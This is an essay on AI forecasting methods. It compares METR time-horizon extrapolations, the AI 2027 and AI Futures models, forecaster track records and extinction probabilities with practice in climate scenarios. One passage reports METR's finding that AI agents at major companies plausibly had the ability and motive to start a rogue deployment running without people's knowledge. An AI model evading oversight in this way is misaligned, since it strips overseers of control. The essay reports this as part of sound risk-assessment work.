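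Even the recent doubling time is uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for the period since 2023 as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. Across that interval, the horizon would multiply by between 25 and 130 over two years. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which nearly triples the growth over two years. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, forecasts that the fast pace will end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending. A year of doubling every 3.5 months followed by a year of doubling every 7 months would multiply the horizon by about 35.

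### What has to be held fixed

The table's seven-month and four-month columns are two interpretations of the same history, and people can't choose which one comes true. High- and low-emissions climate scenarios, by contrast, differ because people act differently in each. The only input to the trend is the date, so extending it produces a prediction.

To turn the trend into a projection, a forecaster would have to state what happens to the factors that have driven it, including the growth of computing power for training and experiments, the number of researchers, the supply of training data and the law. The tasks and the scoring would also have to stay the same.

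The forecaster would then need to know how much each of them contributes. Suppose half of the doublings came from growth in computing power and half from better algorithms, and a treaty halved the doublings from computing power. Six doublings in two years would become 4.5, so the horizon would grow from 12 hours to about 270 hours instead of 768. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so the treaty would probably slow progress on algorithms too. METR's trend gives no way to calculate by how much.

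A trend can also look smooth even though what it measures has changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may have been unusually easy to achieve.

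METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program must be able to grade them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a broader set of tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

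*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with internal data from two AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from measuring different kinds of work, so it doesn't prove METR's figures wrong for METR's tasks. But a planner who reads "768 hours" as 19 weeks of an ordinary employee's job could be very wrong.

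### From task length to harm

Even if the horizon does reach 768 hours, forecasters would still have to work out how much more likely a catastrophe would be. Climate researchers use a chain of models to answer the equivalent question, though the later models are less reliable. One calculates how far the sea rises for a given warming, another which streets flood, and another what the damage costs.

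AI forecasting has no model comparable to those used in climate science. The harm from a more capable system depends on what it tries to do, who can use it and whether anyone would notice in time. If two companies' systems have the same time horizon and attempt the same harmful actions, but one company's monitoring misses 1 per cent of those actions and the other's misses 10 per cent, the second company lets through ten times as many.

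METR's risk assessments do consider these factors together. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one that covered the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning agents running on their own without people knowing. That judgement applies to particular systems at a particular time, and the assessment has no formula for calculating next year's risk from a longer horizon.

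### GATE, an integrated assessment model for AI

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model borrows from climate economics. Spending on chips and software research produces "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. An economic model then calculates how much the economy grows and how much of the gain is reinvested in chips and research.

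GATE is a tool for projection because users can change its settings and compare the results. It calculates investment itself, although investment seems the natural input for users to set. Users must instead supply numbers that nobody has measured, above all the effective compute needed to automate every task. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, raising that requirement by a factor of 1,000 would delay full automation by three years. There is no record of past automation on this scale to test the results against. GATE also leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so its results cover growth and wages but not risk.

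### The AI 2027 team's first model and its critic

*AI 2027* came with a model of when AI would become better at coding than the best human programmers. One version extended METR's trend and gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal attacked this choice in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

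T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the curve makes the horizon infinite after 40 months. This holds whether AI starts with tasks of an hour or a second, so the result depends very little on what AI can do today. titotal argued that the team had little evidence for the curve and that the curve fitted past data poorly.

The team also fixed the 10 per cent figure, although nobody knew its true value. At 5 per cent, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months, and at 15 per cent after about 27. Leaving out this uncertainty made the results look more precise than they were.

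Eli Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, and the team revised the model to include uncertainty about the rate. He defended the upward bend by arguing that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that fully matched them would have an enormous horizon, which steady doubling might take too long to reach. This is a fair argument for some upward bend, but it doesn't establish what shape the bend should have.

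The team replaced the model at the end of 2025. In the new AI Futures Model, computing power and human researchers improve AI software. Better AI then writes more of the code and chooses better experiments, which speeds up the next round of improvements. The team runs the model many times with different settings, so the results reflect uncertainty about those settings. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034.

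In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was a shorter estimate of METR's doubling time.

By August, the team preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If it doubled every three and a half months, it would take about 15 months. These numbers have a clearer meaning than an infinite horizon, but they depend heavily on programmers' own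 guesses about how much AI helps them.

The August revision also clarified what the forecasts assumed about slowdowns. The team had implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some members were assuming there would be none. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

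Their main evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI accounting for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

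Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Treating AI's share as 80 per cent of a doubling gives the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Starting from 1.4 instead of 2 gives only 1.3.

Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. They handled this partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which moved the median arrival of the superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. The IPCC does something similar when it gives less weight to climate models that warmed too fast. But the IPCC still has models that pass the test, while this result depends on runs that were very unlikely under the full model.

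A surprise that large may also mean that the model's structure is wrong. Suppose someone had put a 10 per cent chance on the structure being wrong, and thought that a wrong structure would leave a 30 per cent chance of such a speed-up. After seeing the speed-up, they should raise the chance that the structure is wrong to about 45 per cent. Lifland and colleagues readily discuss what their model got wrong, but reach no firm conclusion.

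They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these methods use the same METR report or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

#### A condition in the text but not in the title

The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it is a conditional probability, P(Y | S), and people control whether the condition is met. A reader might give the superhuman researcher a 70 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with one. If that reader also sees a 50 per cent chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 40 per cent.

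Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, so they hope the condition will fail. This is consistent with their forecast, just as a climate scientist can project severe warming and campaign for lower emissions. But the condition is vague. If a company delays one model for three months and the date passes, people could argue about whether the delay was "substantial". The full title also omits the condition, stating that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

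The update thus has the form of a projection, and an uncertainty range, but it lacks a model that has passed a test.

#### What the speed-up does and does not establish

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If Anthropic had twice the expected computing power for experiments, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, by one model's estimate. A factor of 1.6 would remain unexplained, so this objection alone has limited force.

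The self-reports are a more serious problem. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the typical one would give up 40 per cent of the staff to keep the latest models. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies the models make them only about 1.3 times as fast. But OpenAI's question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the answer understates the gain over having no AI.

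Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything, because METR collected no evidence on it and progress in other fields might be limited by how quickly people can gather data. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it later. This evidence supports the date for the AI researcher much better than the date for AI that outperforms experts at everything.

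### Where the comparison with climate fails

Climate models rest partly on conservation laws. Energy that enters the Earth system must leave it or warm something, and that will still be true in a much hotter world. Much else in the models is approximate, but these laws limit how wrong the models can be. No similar law connects computing power to what AI can do. Scaling laws and METR's trend are patterns in past results, and they could change next year without violating any known principle. Physics does limit how many chips people can make and power, but those limits apply to the amount of computing power, not to what AI can do with it.

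AI also feeds back into its own inputs, because better AI attracts investment and does more of the research that produces the next system. Warming can also release extra greenhouse gas from thawing ground, but people's emissions remain by far the larger cause, so climate modellers can set emissions first and then calculate the warming. An AI modeller who fixes computing power in advance leaves out part of AI's feedback. If the modeller lets computing power vary, they have to model investors and companies as well as AI, as GATE does, and can no longer make the projection conditional on a simple input.

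AI developers publish expectations about events they are trying to bring about, whereas the IPCC's scientists do not control the emissions in their scenarios. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal", which is a plan, a forecast and perhaps an attempt to impress investors. Outsiders also depend on these companies for data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the published part shows that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy that the company had said it "may imminently meet". Nobody outside the company can fully check this claim, whereas climate scientists can check one another's models against public temperature records.

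AI forecasts have the advantage of covering short periods, so their errors show up quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too low. Problems with the AI Futures Model appeared within three months of its August revision. By contrast, a climate scientist who projects the temperature of 2100 will never see the result, and RCP8.5 stayed close to actual emissions for years before it visibly diverged.

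Quick feedback helps only with what people can measure, though. Several years of checking horizons and release dates could give forecasters a tested model of capabilities, perhaps one with computing power as an input, but those checks would not test the step from capability to catastrophe. The short forecast period also leaves little time to act on a correction. If progress is faster than a 2027 forecast predicted, governments may learn of the mistake only when the systems have already arrived.

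## Are probabilities for AI risk worth stating?

A forecaster who guessed OpenAI's revenue for 2025 already knows how accurate the guess was. Someone who gave a 3 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 will never learn much from the result. If it happens, no one will be left to check the forecast. If it doesn't, the result will barely distinguish that forecast from a rival's 0.4 per cent, because the two forecasters gave survival a 97 and a 99.6 per cent chance. Forecasters can use a track record to support a probability for next year's revenue, but they need something else to support a probability of extinction.

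Forecasts are easy to score once the outcome is known. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to something that happened scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. One who gave it 30 per cent scores 0.49, which is worse.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

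In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

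Todd's formal forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd was more bullish than most of the panel.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
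| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

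Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. Todd also overlooked that, when progress is steady, a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026.

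LEAP's experts were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2040. A solution in 2026 wouldn't contradict that figure, but it would suggest the experts had the timing wrong, because 60 per cent spread evenly over 15 years is only about 4 per cent a year.

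Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Other collections give other answers

A different choice of forecasts can reverse the conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the "loudest public predictions". Five had been settled by September, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four settled predictions overstated AI's progress. Radiologists were supposed to be obsolete by 2021, and 2025 was supposed to bring AI that wrote 90 per cent of code, AI that was smarter than any human, and AI agents that joined the workforce. A student who took the radiology forecast literally would have avoided a career that still exists.

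Bold claims attract attention, so a list of them will include many with predicted dates that were too early. A panel's median leaves those claims out. Neither a list of bold claims nor a set of panel medians is a random sample of what people believed.

Older forecasts also have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 352 AI scientists' survey predictions for 32 milestones with events six years later and judged them "just right" overall. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially.

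A count of hits also means little unless the forecaster gave probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48 per cent would be well calibrated if the predictions had been given even odds, but badly overconfident if they had been called nearly certain.

### How is *AI 2027* doing?

Because *AI 2027* gave dates and figures, Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the scenario they had helped write. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

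The scenario's forecasts varied widely in accuracy, which the overall figure does not show. It forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by Todd's count Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

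The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and got 65 per cent. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. For the length of coding tasks, the grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. AI was slightly ahead of a central run of the team's model, but moved at only two-thirds of the pace shown on a graph that the team had published with an error in it.

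*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, similarly found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of the story therefore took six months, a pace of 83 per cent, although these predictions were the easiest to verify.

Some events have differed from the scenario, rather than just happening later. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened by August of that year. The leading American companies were also much closer together than in the scenario. The team's largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though the team suspects it picked a poor survey to measure this.

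The most important measure for the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, because everything that happens in 2027 depends on it. Progress on that measure looked far behind the forecast, even though revenue was ahead, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team had believed AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and had forecast 1.4 times by December. It then decides that the true figures were 1.05 in April and 1.2 in December. The speed-up grew by 0.15, three-quarters of the predicted 0.2, but compared with the original starting estimate of 1.2, it seems not to have grown at all.

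In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This differed from their earlier grades partly because the evidence was better. METR had seen the company's internal data, while the earlier grades relied on the team's guesses. The new figure is still uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anything from about 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

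The grades also cover only the part of the scenario that is easier to predict, before AI does most of the research itself. An accurate revenue forecast for 2026 is weak evidence about what happens after that.

### Does a run of underestimates predict the next one?

Anyone still using a typical forecast from early 2025 should give more weight to fast progress, but that doesn't mean the next forecast will also be too slow.

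Many of the misses shared a cause. The forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench and task length all depended on whether the fast trend would continue, and all failed when it did. Three such misses are therefore evidence of only one mistaken assumption.

Forecasters also learn from their errors. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved. A reader who now moves Todd's newer dates earlier to allow for those mistakes would be correcting them twice.

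The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly a correction can go out of date. They moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In 2025 its model predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive in December 2028, but Eli Lifland preferred 2030 to allow for unknown problems with the model. In August 2026 he was glad he had made that adjustment. Less than three months later, he expected AI to surpass both the best human coders and the best human researchers in 2027.

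### Can anyone justify a probability of extinction?

The best-known figures for extinction come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. These figures are dated, since the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out.

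Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Counting deaths caused by AI so far would not help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this would probably give a very low figure, but only for today's technology, not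 the technology people fear.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much dust they would raise. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

That leaves judgement, which forecasters could defend by citing their record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that exaggerating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who always reports it and one who does so but never goes below 1 per cent. Showing reliably which is better would take about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or a trillion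 with the Brier score, if the two answer different sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

Those totals depend heavily on the set-up. Far fewer questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and all of them concerned rare events. Among 1,000 events whose true chances lie between 0 and 1 per cent and average 0.5 per cent, about five should happen. The cautious forecaster's figures imply ten, and a gap that size would usually be visible in the results. A record can therefore expose someone who exaggerates rare risks in general, but it doesn't answer the objection that elections and extinction are too different.

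The disagreement is also too large to explain by different views on how fast AI is moving. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by giving a 50 per cent chance that dangerously capable AI would exist by 2100, and a 0.76 per cent chance of extinction if it did. Even if the forecaster became certain that such AI would exist, the total would only double to 0.76 per cent, still far below the experts' 3 per cent. Most of the gap would have to come from different views about what happens after such AI exists, and benchmark forecasts provide little evidence about that.

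### Decisions without a number

Critics reply that governments cannot avoid the judgement by refusing to state it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. On expected costs, the rule is worth having if

½ × p × $1,000 billion > $1 billion

where p is the chance of the disaster without the rule. That is true whenever p is above 0.2 per cent. A government that rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if p were lower, even if no official ever wrote down a figure. It doesn't need a precise estimate, only a view on which side of 0.2 per cent the risk lies.

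Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such probabilities in principle. They argue that a government cannot legitimately restrict what people and companies do without giving them a justification, and that a guess is not enough. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Asking for a justification is reasonable when a rule is burdensome and the figure behind it is only a hunch. But they also make a judgement about likelihood when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented below the essay, uncertainty weakens that claim too.

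*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable and work well alongside scenarios. They do make forecasters accountable on questions that settle within a few years, but nobody can hold a forecaster to account over extinction in 2100. The better argument for putting a number on extinction is that it reveals disagreement. Two officials may both call a risk "small" when one means 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in 10,000, and they won't find out until somebody writes the figures down.

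Readers can still misunderstand a stated probability. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of a 15 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe as optimistic. Decimal places can also mislead, because "0.38 per cent" looks like a measurement. "Somewhere below 1 per cent, by my judgement" would be more honest and just as useful for most decisions.

A bigger weakness is that a single probability of doom leaves out what people are assumed to do about the risk. Another reader's comment compared this with asteroids. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but only because of the deflection effort, which a government might cancel after seeing such a low figure. Officials choosing a policy need to compare two projections, P(extinction | policy) and P(extinction | no policy). An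 overall figure of 2 per cent could be correct whether the policy removes nearly all the risk or changes nothing.

Analysts can also express uncertainty without probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence we have, but recommends that policymakers add tools that do not require such guesses.

### What does the average forecaster believe?

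Pooling scattered estimates raises the same questions as averaging climate models: what is in the sample, and what do its members have in common?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the people sampled lean towards high estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. But selection can also lower estimates. Superforecasters, who earned their title by forecasting geopolitics, were the group that underestimated AI the most.

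A pool can also become less varied over time. The tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers, because nobody could wait until 2100 to check their forecasts. Now that the medians are public, future participants have an obvious figure to copy, so their answers could move closer together without any new evidence about AI.

Even a single team can mistake shared assumptions for independent agreement. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder would arrive using three methods, based on task length, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The answers were close, and Daniel Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods had agreed "independently". But the same people had guessed the inputs to all three. They acknowledged that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their views, and new evidence in November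 still surprised them.

When forecasters form separate camps, the average may match nobody's estimate. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and five put it at 20 per cent, the mean is about 10 per cent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten figures and takes the tenth root, is 1.4 per cent. The median is also about 10 per cent, but adding one person to either camp would move it to that camp's estimate.

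The right average depends on why the estimates differ. If a reader thinks each camp has an even chance of being right about how AI works, the law of total probability gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 20, or about 10 per cent. The geometric mean makes more sense if all ten are roughly estimating the same quantity and tend to be wrong by some factor. In the tournament, few people changed their minds even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another, which looks more like two camps than random error.

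In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by factors of 100 or more. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3 per cent. Even if he is correct, a planner who relies on these figures could underestimate the risk. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent, then it is probably below 3 per cent. But a planner who doesn't know which figure is right faces an overall risk of 8.6 per cent (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20).

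Pooled figures therefore need to be published with their spread, because a median alone shows neither the disagreement between experts nor each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that, across LEAP's questions, these two sources each accounted for about half of the total variation.

Readers also need to know the exact question that forecasters were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid would have answered 20 per cent. According to titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error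 in the LEAP survey*, the institute later corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

### The cost of leaving the weights out

The OECD, the UK government and CFG avoided these problems by giving their scenarios no probabilities. But this also has a drawback, which the OECD's "Progress Stalls" shows most clearly. AI has already passed that scenario's ceiling, yet the scenario still appears as one of four plausible futures.

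Suppose a ministry wants to know how likely AI is to handle month-long projects by 2030. It judges the chance to be zero if progress stalls, 10 per cent if it slows, 50 per cent if it continues and 90 per cent if it accelerates. Having no weights for the four scenarios, the ministry treats them as equally likely and gets an overall estimate of 37.5 per cent. Without the stall scenario, which can no longer happen as described, the same method gives 50 per cent. Including it therefore lowers the estimate by a quarter.

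The error can also favour the fast scenarios. The UK's health department left the slow ones out of its tests, which in effect gave them zero weight, and it never had to defend that choice.

Probabilities also go out of date, and people still quote the tournament's 0.38 per cent four years later. But a stated probability gives critics something specific to challenge when the evidence changes. If the OECD had given its stall scenario a 20 per cent probability in October 2025, readers could have asked by the following spring why the figure hadn't changed.

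## Which practices should AI forecasters adopt, and which should they avoid?

Many misreadings of climate and AI scenarios began because readers didn't know something the writers knew, such as a condition the scenario depended on, a doubt about it, or the date when the information was last checked. Forecasters can include these details with little effort, although almost every good practice requires them to give up something, even if it is only a catchy title or an excuse for being wrong.

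### Labels, conditions and names

Forecasters should label each claim as a prediction, a projection or an exploration, because a single report can contain more than one kind. The Government Office for Science, for example, published unconditional predictions alongside its exploratory scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives a clear label when it calls *AI 2027* "a descriptive forecast". The label should also come early. The IPCC's *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) warns in the second sentence of its preface that scenarios are not forecasts. Once writers have labelled a claim a prediction, they cannot later say it was only meant to provoke thought.

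Forecasters should state the conditions a result depends on in the same sentence as the result, and in the title of any chart, because people copy sentences and charts without the surrounding text. Lifland and colleagues left the assumption of no slowdown out of the title of their November update, though including it would have made the title longer and duller. Forecasters can't list every condition, so they should choose the ones that people control and the ones that would change the result most.

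Attaching conditions to forecasts also makes them more useful to officials. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want forecasters to estimate how AI progress would differ under different investment or diplomatic choices. But such forecasts are hard to score. If a forecaster gives one date with a treaty and another without, only one condition can come true, and nobody will find out whether the other date was right.

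Scenario names should describe inputs, as those of the new climate scenarios do. The OECD's "Progress Stalls" does this reasonably well, since the OECD mainly varied the pace of progress. CFG wanted "memorable names", and some of its choices, such as Silicon Blackmail and Licensed Utopia, imply that the ending is good or bad. People in a workshop will remember those longer than "moderate progress, few companies". But a name can also link things that need not occur together. The UK's Take-Off scenario combines very fast progress with unsafe systems and a race between developers, so officials who use the name as shorthand may stop imagining fast progress that goes well.

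### A spread of futures with a review date

Forecasters should avoid publishing a single "default" future, because readers will expect that future even if the forecasters don't. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog accused Daniel Kokotajlo of telling everyone that a year or two was left, Kokotajlo replied that the team's medians had always been later than 2027, with his own at 2028 and Eli Lifland's, from memory, at 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that many people had taken 2027 as a confident forecast, and suggested a tracker on the front page to show how the team's views were changing. The team's regular updates now provide much of that information, but readers would have been less likely to overlook a second story set in 2032.

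A published set of scenarios should include at least one slow case and one fast one. CFG's scenarios run from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of futures, but they largely assume that investment and progress will continue and don't develop a scenario of lasting stagnation.

Each extra scenario takes work, and the number of possible scenarios grows very quickly as uncertain factors are added. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024) describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 such factors, which could combine in more than 15 million ways. The team asked experts about each factor and used a computer to find four clusters in their answers. Katzke notes that scenarios made this way are only as good at predicting as the experts are. If the experts all expect fast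 progress, the scenarios will cover a narrow range, however many factors the study includes.

Every set of scenarios also needs a review date and a list of observable signs that a scenario is failing. CFG warns that even a month or two can substantially change where AI seems to be heading. Readers can tell from its April 2025 cutoff date how old the scenarios are, but not when to stop using them. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would cast doubt on slower scenarios: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Fast scenarios need such signs too, such as a year in which the length of task that AI can complete fails to double.

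Sarma and colleagues also warn against letting signs trigger a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and surpassed benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and governments did not change course dramatically after any one of these milestones. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them. It seems better to let a sign trigger a review of the scenario, and to let the reviewers decide about the policy. The writers may be embarrassed if they have to announce after a review that one of their scenarios is no longer plausible.

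Forecasters should have outsiders review their drafts. CFG consulted 20 experts, none with direct ties to the AI industry. The team had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff more likely, so CFG wrote an ending for each. But review takes time. CFG circulated its first draft in September 2024 and finished the following April, and it added developments as important as the release of DeepSeek's model without structured outside feedback.

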